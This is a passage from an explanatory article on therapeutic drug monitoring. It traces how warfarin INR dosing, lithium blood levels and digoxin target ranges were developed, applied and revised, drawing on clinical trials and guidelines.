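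A loading dose can solve this problem for theophylline, but not for warfarin. It raises the amount of warfarin in the body sooner, but factor II still takes just as long to disappear. The prescribing information advises against routine loading doses because they may cause more bleeding without protecting the patient any faster.

### Why one patient needs several times the dose of another

Most patients end up on 2 to 10 mg of warfarin a day, and two genes account for much of the known variation. CYP2C9 codes for the enzyme that removes the more potent of warfarin's two mirror-image forms, and VKORC1 codes for part of the enzyme that warfarin blocks. According to the prescribing information, people with the common version of both genes usually need 5 to 7 mg a day. People with two copies of a sensitive VKORC1 variant need 3 to 4 mg, and those with two copies of the slowest CYP2C9 variant need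 0.5 to 2 mg. Some people with slow CYP2C9 variants also take more than two to four weeks to show the full effect of a dose, so the usual wait is too short for them.

Nutescu and colleagues estimate that the two genes explain 10% to 45% of the variation in dose. A doctor who knows a patient's genes can make a better first guess but still has to titrate. Trials of choosing the dose by genotype have had mixed results.

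The right dose can also change during treatment. Eating more vitamin K weakens the drug's effect. The antibiotic rifampin speeds up the removal of warfarin, while the heart drug amiodarone and several other antibiotics slow it down. Fever, diarrhoea, heart failure and liver or thyroid disease can also alter the response. A new INR test detects these changes. But drugs that stop platelets from clumping, such as aspirin, make bleeding more likely without affecting the INR, so the test does not detect the added risk.

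### Putting clotting times on one scale

To measure the INR, a laboratory adds calcium and thromboplastin, a reagent that sets off clotting, to the liquid part of the patient's blood and times how long a clot takes to form. Dividing this time by the average for healthy people gives a ratio. Reagents differ in how strongly they respond to warfarin's effect, so the same blood can give very different ratios. The INR corrects for this:

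INR = (patient's clotting time ÷ normal time)^ISI

A higher ISI (international sensitivity index) means the reagent is less sensitive. If a normal sample clots in 12 seconds and the patient's in 24, the ratio is 2.0. With a reagent whose ISI is 1.0, the INR is also 2.0, at the bottom of the usual target range of 2 to 3. With an ISI of 2.4, the same ratio gives an INR of 2.0^2.4, or about 5.3, which is dangerously high.

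The target range corresponds to clotting times of 24 to 36 seconds with the first reagent, but only about 16 to 19 seconds with the second. Measurement errors also have a larger effect with the second reagent. A clotting time measured 5% too long makes the INR 12% too high, compared with 5% too high with the first.

To find a new reagent's ISI, laboratories test the same blood samples with it and with a reference reagent, then plot the logarithms of the two sets of clotting times against each other. They multiply the slope of the line by the reference reagent's ISI to get the new ISI. *International collaborative study for the calibration of a proposed World Health Organization standard* (van der Helm, van Rijn and colleagues, 2026) describes how eight operators in four European laboratories did this for the newest reference reagent, tilting the test tubes by hand. The ISIs they obtained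 ranged from 1.04 to 1.12, with an average of 1.08. At a ratio of 2.5, these extremes would give INRs of 2.6 and 2.8, a difference that would rarely matter to a patient.

Errors in ordinary laboratories can be larger, because the ISI depends on the instrument as well as the reagent. Poller, Triplett and colleagues tested 95 local systems and found that INRs calculated with the manufacturer's ISI were on average 14.4% too high, so a true INR of 2.5 would read about 2.9. When each laboratory worked out its own ISI from calibration samples, the average error fell to about 1%. *Challenges in PT/INR harmonization across the total testing process* reports that many laboratories still skip local calibration. Portable meters can also give wrong readings, as the faulty INRatio meter did.

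### How an unnoticed change of reagent led to overdosing

Jack Hirsh, a Canadian haematologist who helped uncover the problem, traces it in *Solving the mystery of excessive warfarin-induced bleeding* (2014) to the American Heart Association's 1954 recommendation to aim for a clotting-time ratio of 2.0 to 2.5. Laboratories in New York were then using a sensitive reagent that a local haematologist made from human brain tissue. In the 1960s, laboratories in the United States and Canada switched to less sensitive commercial reagents made from rabbit brain. Doctors kept aiming for similar ratios, and later for somewhat higher ones, so they had to give more warfarin to reach them, and they did not notice that doses had risen.

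The first clear sign came from a late-1970s trial in which Hirsh's group compared warfarin with low-dose heparin after a clot in the leg. Of 33 patients on warfarin, 7 bled. Colleagues did not believe the result, so the group ran a second trial, in which 9 of 53 bled.

In 1980 Hirsh presented these findings in London, where the British specialist Leon Poller objected that they did not match British experience. Poller's patients had slightly higher ratios than Hirsh's but took about 4 mg of warfarin a day, while Hirsh's took more than 5 mg. Poller had just surveyed seven countries and found average daily doses ranging from about 2 mg to more than 8 mg.

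The two then tested the explanation in a randomised trial, published in 1982. One group received the usual North American treatment, and the other received enough warfarin to reach a ratio of about 2.0 with Poller's more sensitive reagent. The second group's average dose was only 16% lower, at 4.9 mg a day instead of 5.8 mg, but just 2 of its 47 patients bled, compared with 11 of 49 in the first group. One patient in each group had another clot.

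Each group had only one new clot, so the trial could not rule out some loss of protection. A later trial in 210 patients with new tissue heart valves had similar results. About 2% of patients in each group had major clots, while major bleeding occurred in 4.6% of patients at an INR of 2.5 to 4.0 and in none at 2.0 to 2.25.

The World Health Organization introduced the INR in reports from 1977 and 1983, but North American institutions were slow to adopt it. Hirsh's hospital laboratory began reporting it in 1985 alongside the old ratio, which it dropped six months later. A survey published in 1992 found that only 21% of US hospitals reported INRs. According to Hirsh, some pathologists saw the system as an intrusion, and manufacturers did not want to pay to calibrate their reagents. In his talks, Hirsh persuaded most doctors with a slide showing that one blood sample gave ratios from 1.3 to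 4.0, depending on the reagent, but a single INR of 2.0. Most US laboratories had switched by 1995.

The doctors of the 1960s and 1970s correctly measured the drug's effect, compared the result with the target and adjusted the dose, but the same test result now corresponded to a stronger effect on the patient. More frequent tests would only have kept patients closer to the wrong target. The error came to light through a comparison of doses and bleeding rates between countries, which no doctor could have made from a single patient's record.

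### A dosing rule, step by step

If the patient's genotype is unknown, the usual first dose is 2 to 5 mg a day, or less for frail or elderly patients. The prescribing information recommends testing the INR daily until it is stable within the target range, and then every one to four weeks. Early readings come before the drug's full effect, so they are mainly useful for identifying patients who are responding too strongly.

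After this first phase, a simple rule can guide the dose. *Optimizing warfarin dosing for patients with atrial fibrillation using machine learning* (Petch, Nelson and colleagues, 2024) sets out one for a target INR of 2 to 3. The rule changes the total weekly dose, which allows smaller adjustments than changing every daily tablet would.

| INR | What to do |
|---|---|
| Below 1.5 | Raise the weekly dose by 15% |
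| 1.5 to 1.99 | Raise it by 10% |
| 2.0 to 3.0 | Leave it unchanged |
| Above 3.0 but below 4.0 | Lower it by 10% |
| 4.0 to 4.99 | Give no warfarin for one day, then lower the weekly dose by 10% |
| 5.0 or more | Give no warfarin until the INR is back in range, then lower the weekly dose by 15% |

For example, a patient might take 5 mg a day, or 35 mg a week, and have an INR of 1.7. The rule gives a new weekly dose of 38.5 mg. The doctor prescribes 6 mg on three days of the week and 5 mg on the other four, which makes 38 mg, and tests again after one to two weeks, when most of the change has taken effect. The INR is now 2.3, so the dose stays the same. It would also stay the same if the next reading were 2.8, because a difference of that size may be random variation.

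Some months later the patient takes metronidazole, an antibiotic that slows the removal of warfarin, and the INR rises to 4.4. The doctor stops warfarin for a day and lowers the weekly dose to about 34 mg. This helps while the patient is on the antibiotic, but afterwards the lower dose is too small and the INR falls below 2. The rule does not account for why a reading has changed, so the prescribing information recommends extra tests whenever the patient starts or stops another medicine.

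The effects of too high a dose are partly reversible. If a patient isn't bleeding and the INR is below 10, Nutescu and colleagues consider it enough to withhold warfarin for a time and then lower the dose. If the INR is above 10, they recommend a small dose of vitamin K by mouth, which lowers the INR within 24 hours. Patients who are bleeding need vitamin K by slow injection into a vein. If their lives are in danger, they also need clotting factors from donated blood, though these treatments don't undo the damage from a bleed into the brain.

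### Time in therapeutic range

Time in therapeutic range is the usual measure of how well a clinic controls warfarin. Because patients have tests only every few weeks, researchers assume the INR moves in a straight line from one test to the next. They then count the days on which the line is between 2 and 3.

Suppose a patient's INR rises steadily by 0.05 a day, and tests show 1.6 on day 0, 2.6 on day 20 and 3.4 on day 36. The INR enters the target range at 2.0 on day 8 and reaches the upper limit of 3.0 on day 28. The patient is in range for 20 of the 36 days, or 56%, although only one of the three tests is in range.

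This calculation misses anything that happens between tests, such as a brief spike in INR during a course of antibiotics. It also counts an INR of 3.1 the same as one of 8, although the risk of bleeding into the brain rises sharply only above about 3.5. Two clinics can therefore have the same time in range but quite different rates of harm.

NEJM Clinician gives averages of 56% in retrospective studies and 65% in randomised trials. The Society of Hospital Medicine reports a higher average, 76%, in Sweden, where clinics in a national registry use the same web-based dosing program. Patients there had a test about every 23 days, so their better control did not depend on very frequent testing.

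### Following a rule, using a computer or testing at home

The RE-LY trial compared warfarin with the newer drug dabigatran in people with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm that can cause clots and strokes. Its organisers gave doctors a simple rule for warfarin: leave the dose alone when the INR was in range, and otherwise change the weekly dose by 10% to 15%. In *Variation in warfarin dose adjustment practice*, Van Spall and colleagues (2012) examined how closely the doses of 6,022 patients at 912 centres in 44 countries matched this rule.

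Agreement between the doses given and the rule accounted for 87% of the variation in time in range between centres and 55% of the variation between countries. For every 10% increase in agreement, a centre's time in range was about 6 percentage points higher, and the combined rate of strokes, clots elsewhere in the body and major bleeds was 8% lower (confidence interval 0% to 15% lower).

These figures probably overstate the rule's effect. Van Spall and colleagues could not tell whether doctors had used the rule or had made the same choices independently. Centres with more stable patients also appear to follow the rule more closely, because it prescribes no change when the INR is in range, and most doctors would leave the dose alone then anyway. The analysis adjusted for differences between patients, centres and countries, but such adjustments rarely account for every difference.

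A machine-learning system has not clearly improved on the rule. Petch and colleagues trained it on the records of 22,502 patients from three other trials and checked it against RE-LY data. For every 10% increase in doses that agreed with the system, time in range was 6.8 points higher, and strokes, clots and major bleeds were 11% lower. The figures for the simple rule were 6.1 points and 10%. This comparison has the same weakness as the RE-LY analysis, because no patient received doses chosen by the system.

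Randomised trials of computer-assisted dosing are more informative. Nieuwlaat, Connolly and colleagues (2011), in *Computerized clinical decision support systems for therapeutic drug monitoring and dosing*, found 14 of them for warfarin and related drugs. Overall, computer-assisted dosing increased time in range. However, only one of the six trials with a usable comparison of patients' outcomes found an improvement, and it had 75 patients. In the largest trial, with 13,219 patients, computer-assisted dosing increased time in range but made no significant difference to bleeding or clots. Either the improvement in INR was too small to matter much, or time in range is only a rough guide to patients' outcomes.

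Patients can also test themselves at home with a drop of blood from a fingertip. In a US trial published by David Matchar and colleagues in 2010, 2,922 patients either tested themselves weekly or had monthly tests at a clinic. Home testing raised time in range from 62% to 66%, but did not significantly delay the first stroke, major bleed or death.

A 2016 Cochrane review of 28 trials by Carl Heneghan and colleagues was more favourable. Patients who tested themselves had about 30% fewer clots than those under standard care, and patients who also adjusted their own doses had about 50% fewer, although major bleeding was no less common in either group. The trials included only people willing and able to use the meter, so the results may not apply to patients who would struggle with it.

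### Drugs that made routine monitoring unnecessary

For most patients, replacing warfarin has simplified treatment more than any improvement in dosing has. Direct oral anticoagulants (apixaban, dabigatran, edoxaban and rivaroxaban) each block a single clotting protein, whereas warfarin interrupts the supply of several. Their effect peaks within about four hours, compared with four to five days for warfarin, and their half-lives range from 5 to 17 hours. Nutescu and colleagues add that the drugs' effect rises in proportion to the dose and that their safety margin is wide. Doctors can therefore prescribe a standard dose without routine clotting tests.

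Doctors still have to check the kidneys, which remove about 80% of dabigatran. In people with severe kidney disease, total exposure to the drug is about six times normal. But doctors can usually allow for this when choosing the dose, because a kidney function test before treatment gives a fair idea of how much of the drug will accumulate.

In a 2014 paper in *The Lancet*, Christian Ruff and colleagues pooled the four large trials comparing these drugs with warfarin. At the higher doses tested, patients on the new drugs had 19% fewer strokes and clots elsewhere in the body, and about half as many bleeds inside the skull, but about 25% more bleeding in the gut. The advantage in major bleeding was much smaller at centres that controlled warfarin well.

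The trials compared unmonitored new drugs with monitored warfarin, so they do not show whether adjusting the doses of the new drugs by blood test would help. Clinics also have no target level to aim for, because researchers have not established the levels at which bleeding or clotting becomes more likely.

### Patients who do better on warfarin or a related drug

Rheumatic heart disease, which follows an untreated throat infection and scars the heart valves, is one exception. The INVICTUS trial compared rivaroxaban with warfarin and related drugs in 4,531 people who had both this disease and atrial fibrillation. The participants lived in Africa, Asia and Latin America and were 50.5 years old on average (American College of Cardiology, *INVICTUS*, 2022).

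In *Rivaroxaban in Rheumatic Heart Disease–Associated Atrial Fibrillation*, Shoamanesh, Connolly and colleagues report that patients taking rivaroxaban died sooner than those on the older drugs, surviving an average of 1,608 days during the trial compared with 1,680. Major bleeding did not differ significantly. Investigators had had reason to expect that rivaroxaban would do at least as well, since it requires no laboratory monitoring.

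Better control of clotting may not explain the whole result. 2 Minute Medicine's *Rivaroxaban does not prevent cardiovascular events in rheumatic heart disease patients* notes that the extra deaths were mainly sudden or from heart failure, and that more patients stopped taking rivaroxaban than the older drugs. Regular INR visits might also have helped patients because clinic staff could notice other problems, but the trial could not separate that effect from the drug's.

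Mechanical heart valves are another exception. In the RE-ALIGN trial, which John Eikelboom and colleagues published in 2013, doctors did adjust the dose of the new drug, dabigatran, by blood test, raising it if the trough level was below 50 nanograms per millilitre. Strokes occurred in 9 of 168 patients on dabigatran and in none of 84 on warfarin, and major bleeding was also more common on dabigatran. The investigators stopped the trial early. The target level came from patients with atrial fibrillation and may have been too low for blood in contact with an artificial valve. But the extra bleeding suggests that a higher target might not have been safe either.

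The FRAIL-AF trial, published in 2023, compared frail older people who stayed on warfarin or a related drug with those who switched to a direct oral anticoagulant. According to The Hospitalist, its Dutch investigators expected less bleeding after the switch but found more. U.S. Pharmacist's *NOACs Not Advised for Frail Elderly With AFib* reports that 101 of 662 patients who switched had a major or otherwise significant bleed within a year, compared with 62 of 661 who did not, a difference of about 6 patients in every 100. Too few clots occurred to show whether switching affected them.

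These patients were 83 years old on average and had already tolerated the older drugs. People who had bled badly or could not keep their INR in range would often have stopped taking them before the trial. The trial therefore gives a reason to keep a stable patient on the same drug, but it does not show that a frail person starting treatment should choose warfarin.

The European Society of Cardiology's 2024 guideline on atrial fibrillation gives similar advice. It recommends direct oral anticoagulants for most patients, but warfarin or a related drug for those with a mechanical valve or moderate or severe narrowing of the mitral valve, a common result of rheumatic disease. It recommends that patients who spend less than 70% of their time in range switch to a direct oral anticoagulant if they are eligible. Patients aged 75 or over who are stable on warfarin or a related drug and take several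 other medicines may stay on it.

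## Lithium: adjusting the dose to a blood level

Lithium has no counterpart to the INR, and a doctor may need years to tell whether it is preventing a patient's episodes of mania or depression. Dunner (1998), in *Lithium Carbonate*, puts the average at about four episodes in 10 years. If episodes came at random at that rate, an untreated patient would have a two-in-three chance of staying well for a year, and a drug that halved the rate would raise that only to about four in five. An untreated patient's chance of staying well would take seven and a half years to fall to 5%.

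Patients in trials tend to relapse sooner, but a doctor still can't tell which of them lithium is helping. *Lithium Treatment Over the Lifespan in Bipolar Disorders* cites a Cochrane review in which 36% of patients relapsed within a year on lithium, compared with 61% on placebo. Out of 100 patients who take lithium for a year, roughly 25 stay well because of it and 39 would have stayed well anyway.

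Poisoning, by contrast, can develop within days, so doctors go by the blood level.

### From salt substitute to blood test

John Cade came to lithium through a mistaken theory. According to *An Overview of the Effects of Lithium on Alzheimer's Disease*, he thought mania was a kind of intoxication caused by too much of some normal body product in the circulation. To look for this substance, he injected patients' urine into guinea pigs. *The Rise of a Legend* reports that urine from manic patients seemed to kill the animals at a third of the dose needed with other people's urine, but this finding was wrong. Cade used lithium to dissolve uric acid, one of the substances he suspected, and the lithium appeared to calm the animals. He then gave it to 10 manic patients, some of whom improved enough to leave hospital.

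He had no means of measuring lithium in the blood, and his first patient died of lithium poisoning in 1950.

Cade's 1949 report also came at a bad time. In the late 1940s, American companies sold lithium chloride as a table-salt substitute for people with heart disease or high blood pressure, who used as much as they liked. Many of them were avoiding sodium, and a shortage of sodium makes the kidneys retain lithium. *Lithium orotate* mentions several deaths, while *A History of the Pharmacological Treatment of Bipolar Disorder* refers to many. The FDA banned the products in 1949, and American psychiatrists hardly used lithium until the mid-1960s.

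Trials continued in Australia and Denmark. *Lithium orotate* links the revival of American interest to the flame photometer, an instrument that measures the light lithium gives off when a sample is heated in a flame. Hospital laboratories could use it to track a patient's blood lithium level accurately. The FDA approved lithium for acute mania in 1970 and for preventing further episodes in 1974.

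### Taking the sample and setting the dose

Lithium is in some ways an easy drug to dose. The kidneys remove almost all of it unchanged, it does not bind to proteins in the blood, and doubling the dose doubles the level. If a patient taking 800 mg a day has a level of 0.5 mmol/L and the target is 0.7, the new dose should be 800 × 0.7 ÷ 0.5, or 1,120 mg. In practice the doctor would choose a convenient dose nearby, such as 1,000 mg, which should give about 0.63.

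The calculation depends on taking the sample at the right time. The level peaks about an hour and a half after a standard tablet and four hours or more after a slow-release one, so doctors by convention take the sample 12 hours after the last dose, give or take an hour. If the half-life is 24 hours, the level at 16 hours would be about 11% lower than at 12. A patient who takes the morning tablet before the blood test can have a much higher reading.

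The 12-hour sample measures the trough level in someone who takes lithium twice a day, but in someone who takes it once a day it comes halfway between doses and reads 10% to 15% higher on the same daily amount. Nolen, Licht and colleagues (2019), in *What is the optimal serum level for lithium in the maintenance treatment*, report that an international task force still recommended the same targets for both schedules. They also warn about people with very active kidneys, particularly young men, whose level swings widely over the day. These patients can have a low 12-hour reading on a high dose, and a doctor who raises the dose to correct it may poison them.

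After any change in dose, the doctor should wait five or six days for lithium to reach a steady level in the blood before testing. Older people and those with poor kidney function need 10 to 12 days. The task force recommends the following ranges for long-term treatment.

| Patient | Target level (mmol/L) |
|---|---|
| Adult aged 18 to 65 | 0.60–0.80 |
| The same, responding well but troubled by side effects | 0.40–0.60 |
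| The same, responding poorly but tolerating the drug | 0.80–1.00 |
| Aged 65 to 79 | Usually 0.40–0.60, at most 0.70 or 0.80 |
| Aged 80 or over | Usually 0.40–0.60, at most 0.70 |

The ranges for adults had the support of 94% of the members who voted, but there was no consensus on those for older people.

NICE, which issues clinical guidelines in England, also recommends 0.6 to 0.8 for people starting lithium. Its 2014 guideline suggests trying 0.8 to 1.0 for at least six months if a patient has relapsed on lithium before or still has troublesome symptoms. The 2018 Canadian guideline gives 0.6 to 1.0. Acute mania calls for higher levels, though the range on the US label has fallen. Jefferson (2002), in *Rediscovering the art of lithium therapy*, quotes 1.0 to 1.5 from the labels of the time, and the current label gives 0.8 to 1.2.

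NICE recommends measuring the level weekly until it is stable, then every three months for the rest of the first year, and every six months after that. Older patients, those taking drugs that interact with lithium, and those whose last level was 0.8 or higher should continue with tests every three months. Everyone should have kidney, thyroid and calcium tests every six months.

### Why patient records are a poor guide to the right level

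Surprisingly little evidence supports these ranges for a drug psychiatrists have prescribed for half a century. Nolen and colleagues looked for trials that met six criteria, including random assignment to levels fixed in advance, and found none. When they relaxed the criteria, they found seven trials, most of them small. Patients with higher levels had fewer recurrences in four of the trials, and there was no clear difference in the other three.

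In ordinary practice, doctors raise the lithium dose of patients who are doing badly and keep patients who do well on a low dose at that dose. High doses can then look useless or even harmful when they are only a sign of severe illness, so researchers cannot find the best blood level just by checking which levels went with the fewest relapses.

In a nationwide study, *Dosing levels of antipsychotics and mood stabilizers in bipolar disorder*, lithium was associated with a 35% lower risk of relapse at low doses, 39% at standard doses and only 12% at high doses, compared with non-use. The smaller reduction at high doses is more likely because those patients were harder to treat than because a higher dose protects so much less.

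### The Gelenberg trial

In 1989, Alan Gelenberg and colleagues avoided this problem by randomly assigning patients to a level. Until then, doctors had good reason to keep levels low. For example, *Side Effects and Toxicity of Lithium* (Apter, Apter and Tyano, 1982) advised using the lowest level that worked, which might be 0.4.

The trial enrolled 94 people with bipolar disorder who had been well for at least two months. Half were assigned a target lithium level of 0.8 to 1.0 mmol/L and half a target of 0.4 to 0.6. The physician who adjusted the doses knew which group each patient was in, but the patients and the clinicians who assessed them did not. For patients whose level had to be lowered, the physician replaced 300 mg capsules with identical-looking 150 mg ones, which halved the dose at once.

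During up to three and a half years of follow-up, 13% of the higher-level group relapsed, compared with 38% of the lower-level group. Side effects were more common at the higher level. The result seemed to establish 0.8 to 1.0 as the better range for any patient who could tolerate it.

Perlis, Sachs and colleagues (2002) reanalyzed the trial in *Effect of Abrupt Change From Standard to Low Serum Levels of Lithium*, taking into account each patient's lithium level before it began. When their model included both the earlier level and the assigned level, only the combination of the two predicted relapse. Patients whose level dropped from the standard range to the low one relapsed more often than those who stayed in their earlier range. Patients who stayed in the low range did about as well as those who stayed in the standard range, though the groups were too small to rule out a real difference.

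Such a result could arise even if the level itself made no difference. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 13% of patients relapse at either level if their level stays the same, and that an abrupt cut raises the relapse rate by 30 percentage points. If four-fifths of the low group have just had their dose cut, 37% of that group will relapse, almost exactly what the trial found.

Another possible explanation is that the patients who entered the trial on a high level needed it, since their earlier levels had been reached through years of adjustment. Perlis and colleagues looked for signs that these patients were more severely ill, such as more episodes in the past three years, and found none. But a patient could need more lithium without having had more episodes, particularly if the higher dose had been preventing them. Patients who moved from a low level to a high one might have helped to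 separate the two explanations, but there were only five.

### Telling the effect of a dose from the effect of changing it

Studies of stopping lithium altogether support the idea that a sudden fall is harmful. Faedda, Suppes and colleagues compared people who stopped over 1 to 14 days with people who stopped over 15 to 30 days, after an average of about four years of treatment. It took 4 months for half of the fast group to relapse, and 20 months for half of the slow group. Both groups stopped completely, so the final dose does not explain the difference. The patients were not randomised, and some may have stopped suddenly because they were already becoming manic, but the difference is large.

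This complicates the evidence that lithium works. In several early trials, patients who were doing well on lithium either stayed on it or switched abruptly to placebo. Dunner lists one from 1970 in which none of the 28 patients who stayed on lithium relapsed, compared with 55% of the 22 who switched. Part of that difference may be an effect of withdrawal, which patients who had never taken lithium would not have experienced.

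The best evidence that the lithium level matters, independently of any recent fall in it, comes from a trial of another drug, quetiapine, that Nolen and colleagues describe. Patients who had recovered on quetiapine either continued it or switched to lithium or placebo. They were not taking lithium beforehand, so their lithium levels had not just fallen. An automatic system was supposed to prompt doctors to bring every lithium patient to at least 0.6 mmol/L, but it apparently failed, and 137 patients stayed below that level.

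| Lithium level (mmol/L) | Risk of recurrence relative to placebo (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|
| Below 0.40 | 0.66 (0.42–1.03) |
| 0.40 to 0.59 | 1.05 (0.67–1.63) |
| 0.60 to 0.79 | 0.35 (0.23–0.52) |
| 0.80 to 0.99 | 0.24 (0.14–0.42) |
| 1.00 to 1.20 | 0.50 (0.21–1.22) |

Patients were not randomly assigned to these levels either, and those who skip tablets have low levels and may relapse for other reasons. Still, a threshold near 0.6 looks plausible for the average patient. The case for going from 0.7 to 0.9 is much weaker, since the confidence intervals overlap a great deal. So the advantage of high levels is probably smaller than it appeared in Gelenberg's trial, but that doesn't mean low levels are just as good.

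A doctor treating one patient faces the same difficulty. If someone relapses two months after a cut from 0.9 to 0.5, the new level may be too low for them, or they may be reacting to the drop. If they recover after the doctor raises the dose again, that doesn't show which explanation is right, because most episodes end eventually anyway. The doctor may still conclude that this patient needs 0.9 for life.

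The remedy is to lower the dose gradually and wait much longer before judging the result. The blood level settles within about a week, but the extra risk from a rapid fall seems to last for months. Perlis and colleagues recommend taking at least two weeks to withdraw lithium, but admit that nobody knows the best rate.

### When the same level means different things

Lithium does its most serious damage in the brain, but it passes there slowly from the blood. A person who has never taken lithium and swallows a large overdose can have a very high blood level for some hours while little has reached the brain. If the kidneys work well, they may clear much of the drug before it gets there. When the blood level has risen gradually over several weeks, lithium has had time to build up in the brain, so the patient can be confused and unsteady at a blood level that would barely affect the first person.

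Jefferson reports that sudden overdoses are often better tolerated for this reason, and that some patients have been poisoned at levels inside the usual range. Perlis and colleagues cite a brain-imaging study that found only a weak correlation between blood and brain levels in people with blood levels of 0.6 to 1.0.

Doctors need to know both the patient's lithium level and how the patient reached it. In 2015 an international group of poisoning specialists, EXTRIP, recommended dialysis above 4.0 mmol/L if the kidneys are impaired, and at any level if the patient has seizures, a dangerous heart rhythm or reduced consciousness. Earlier warning signs are a worsening tremor, slurred speech, unsteady walking, vomiting and diarrhoea. Severe poisoning can kill or permanently damage the part of the brain that controls balance.

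### What raises the level on an unchanged dose

The kidneys handle lithium much as they handle sodium. When the body is short of salt or water, they reabsorb more of both, and the lithium level rises even if the dose stays the same. Heavy sweating, a stomach upset or a new low-salt diet can cause this.

Lithium poisoning can also make itself worse, because vomiting and diarrhoea dehydrate the patient, causing the kidneys to retain more lithium. Many patients on lithium already pass a lot of urine because the drug weakens the kidneys' ability to concentrate it. Some assume that drinking fluids is the cause and cut back, which Jefferson calls quite dangerous.

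Several common medicines also cause the kidneys to remove less lithium. Thiazide diuretics, often prescribed for high blood pressure, make the body lose sodium, and the kidneys compensate by reabsorbing more sodium and lithium. ACE inhibitors and related blood-pressure drugs can have a similar effect, as can most anti-inflammatory painkillers, such as ibuprofen. Aspirin and paracetamol should not cause problems.

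Since the level is inversely proportional to clearance, a drug that cuts clearance by a quarter raises the level by a third, from 0.8 to almost 1.1 mmol/L, and a 40% cut would raise it to 1.3. Most of the rise would happen within a week or two, but the next routine test might be months away, so Hitchings treats an extra test as essential when a patient on lithium starts a thiazide or an ACE inhibitor. The doctor who prescribes these drugs is usually not the psychiatrist, and people can buy ibuprofen without seeing any doctor.

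In a 2004 study, David Juurlink and colleagues examined the records of 10,615 older people taking lithium in Ontario, 413 of whom were admitted to hospital with lithium poisoning. The risk was about seven times higher in the month after starting an ACE inhibitor, and about five times higher after starting a loop diuretic, a stronger kind of diuretic that doctors often use for heart failure. The study found no clear increase with thiazides or anti-inflammatory painkillers. The thiazide result is surprising because that interaction is well established, but doctors may have known about it and lowered the lithium dose in advance.

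### Harm that builds up within the range

A patient whose lithium level stays within the target range for 20 years can still lose kidney function. Researchers disagree about the size of this risk. In 2012 Rebecca McKnight and colleagues pooled the available studies and found that about 0.5% of patients on lithium had needed dialysis or a transplant, and that the average loss of kidney function was small and uncertain. In 2015 Brian Shine and colleagues used laboratory records from Oxford to show that people on lithium developed moderate chronic kidney disease at nearly twice the rate of others. The risk was greater for those with above-average lithium levels.

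*Lithium and its effects* (Manchia, Paribello and colleagues, 2024) cites reports that episodes above 0.8 mmol/L were more harmful to the kidneys than the length of treatment or the average level. If so, two patients whose routine tests both show 0.7 mmol/L could face different risks, because a test every few months will miss most brief peaks.

Adjusting the dose to the blood level can even hide kidney damage. As the kidneys fail, lithium accumulates, the next test reads high, and the doctor lowers the dose until the level is back in range. But a patient who needed 1,000 mg a day to reach 0.7 and now needs only 700 mg has lost about 30% of their ability to clear the drug. The doctor would notice this by comparing doses over the years or by measuring kidney function separately, which is why the guidelines call for testing kidney function as well as lithium levels.

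Deciding whether to stop lithium after finding kidney damage is hard, because the kidneys may not recover after long treatment and stopping the drug carries its own risk. *Lithium withdrawal and relapse in bipolar disorder when kidney function deteriorates* (De Andrés-Lobo, Vallecillo Adame and colleagues, 2024) describes a 49-year-old man whose manic episodes had always followed interruptions in his lithium. His doctors withdrew it when his kidneys deteriorated, and he relapsed. Jefferson adds that lithium occasionally fails to work when a patient restarts it.

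Thyroid damage is easier to manage. Lithium can make the gland underactive, which Shine and colleagues found at more than twice the usual rate in patients taking the drug. These patients can take thyroid hormone and stay on lithium. The danger is that a doctor might mistake the symptoms, which include tiredness, weight gain and low mood, for a return of depression and raise the lithium dose. Lithium can also overstimulate the parathyroid glands, which control calcium, and this can raise blood calcium enough to cloud thinking. According to Jefferson, no guideline in 2002 specified how often to check calcium.

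### How often patients have the tests

A British audit published in 2010 by Collins and colleagues examined the records of 3,373 patients at 38 mental health trusts. Before starting lithium, 84% had a recorded kidney test and 82% a thyroid test. Among those who had taken it for a year or more, only 30% had as many lithium levels on record as NICE recommended at the time, while 55% had enough kidney tests and 50% enough thyroid tests.

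The true figures may have been somewhat better, because family doctors may have done tests whose results never reached the psychiatric notes. NICE's standard was also stricter then, and asked for a lithium level every three months for every patient. But about half the patients did not have their kidney and thyroid tests, which were due only twice a year.

Testing does not guarantee a useful result. *Simulating therapeutic drug monitoring results for dose individualisation to maintain investigator blinding* (Lesosky, Joska and Decloedt, 2017) describes a 24-week trial of lithium for people with HIV-related cognitive problems. An investigator adjusted doses towards a level of 0.6 to 1.0 mmol/L. Despite scheduled tests and 82 recommendations to raise the dose in the lithium group, the median level was 0.53, so more than half of the readings were below the target. Patients had missed doses, and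 some arrived late for appointments, so their samples were taken at the wrong time.

Raising the dose in response to such a reading can be dangerous. Suppose a patient takes only 60% of their tablets and has a level of 0.45. The doctor, assuming full doses, raises the prescription by half to reach about 0.7. If the patient then goes into hospital and nurses give them every tablet, the level will rise above 1.1. When a patient in the trial had an unexpectedly low level on an ordinary dose and a higher dose seemed unsafe, the investigators sensibly left the dose alone and asked the clinic to find out whether the patient was taking the tablets.

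## Digoxin: how the target range itself was revised

In the 1970s, the accepted therapeutic range for digoxin was 0.8 to 2.0 nanograms per millilitre of blood (ng/mL). Many specialists now aim for 0.5 to 0.9 in patients with heart failure, so a level of 1.5, once in the middle of the range, is now well above it. The original range came from comparing patients with and without signs of poisoning. The newer one came from comparing death rates, and the evidence for it is weaker than the size of the change might suggest.

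### A blood test for digoxin

For most of the drug's history, doctors adjusted the dose much as Withering had, by watching for benefit and for signs of poisoning. In 1969 Thomas Smith and colleagues published a test that measured digoxin in the blood within an hour. A technician adds radioactive digoxin to the patient's serum, along with antibodies that bind digoxin. The radioactive digoxin competes with the patient's own for the antibodies, so the more digoxin the patient's blood contains, the less radioactive digoxin the antibodies bind.

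Patients with normal kidneys and no signs of poisoning had average digoxin levels of 1.1 ng/mL on 0.25 mg a day and 1.4 ng/mL on 0.50 mg a day. Patients with heart-rhythm disturbances that doctors attributed to digoxin averaged 3.3 ng/mL, and the two groups' levels hardly overlapped.

Smith and Haber (1970), in *Digoxin intoxication*, studied 48 patients with rhythm disturbances caused by digoxin, 131 with no signs of poisoning, and 48 whose signs were equivocal. Clear cases are easier to tell apart, but doctors need the blood test most for the equivocal ones, since tiredness, nausea and an irregular pulse can also come from heart disease or other illnesses.

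The overlap can be large in ordinary practice. *Failure of current digoxin monitoring for toxicity* (Gona, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2023) cites a study of 851 emergency patients who had a digoxin test. Only 41 of the 139 patients with a level of 1.2 or higher had symptoms of poisoning.

Comparing poisoned and unpoisoned patients shows roughly the blood level at which poisoning becomes common, but not whether patients live longer at 1.8 ng/mL than at 0.8, or whether 0.6 is too low to help them.

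### Waiting to take the sample, and checking potassium

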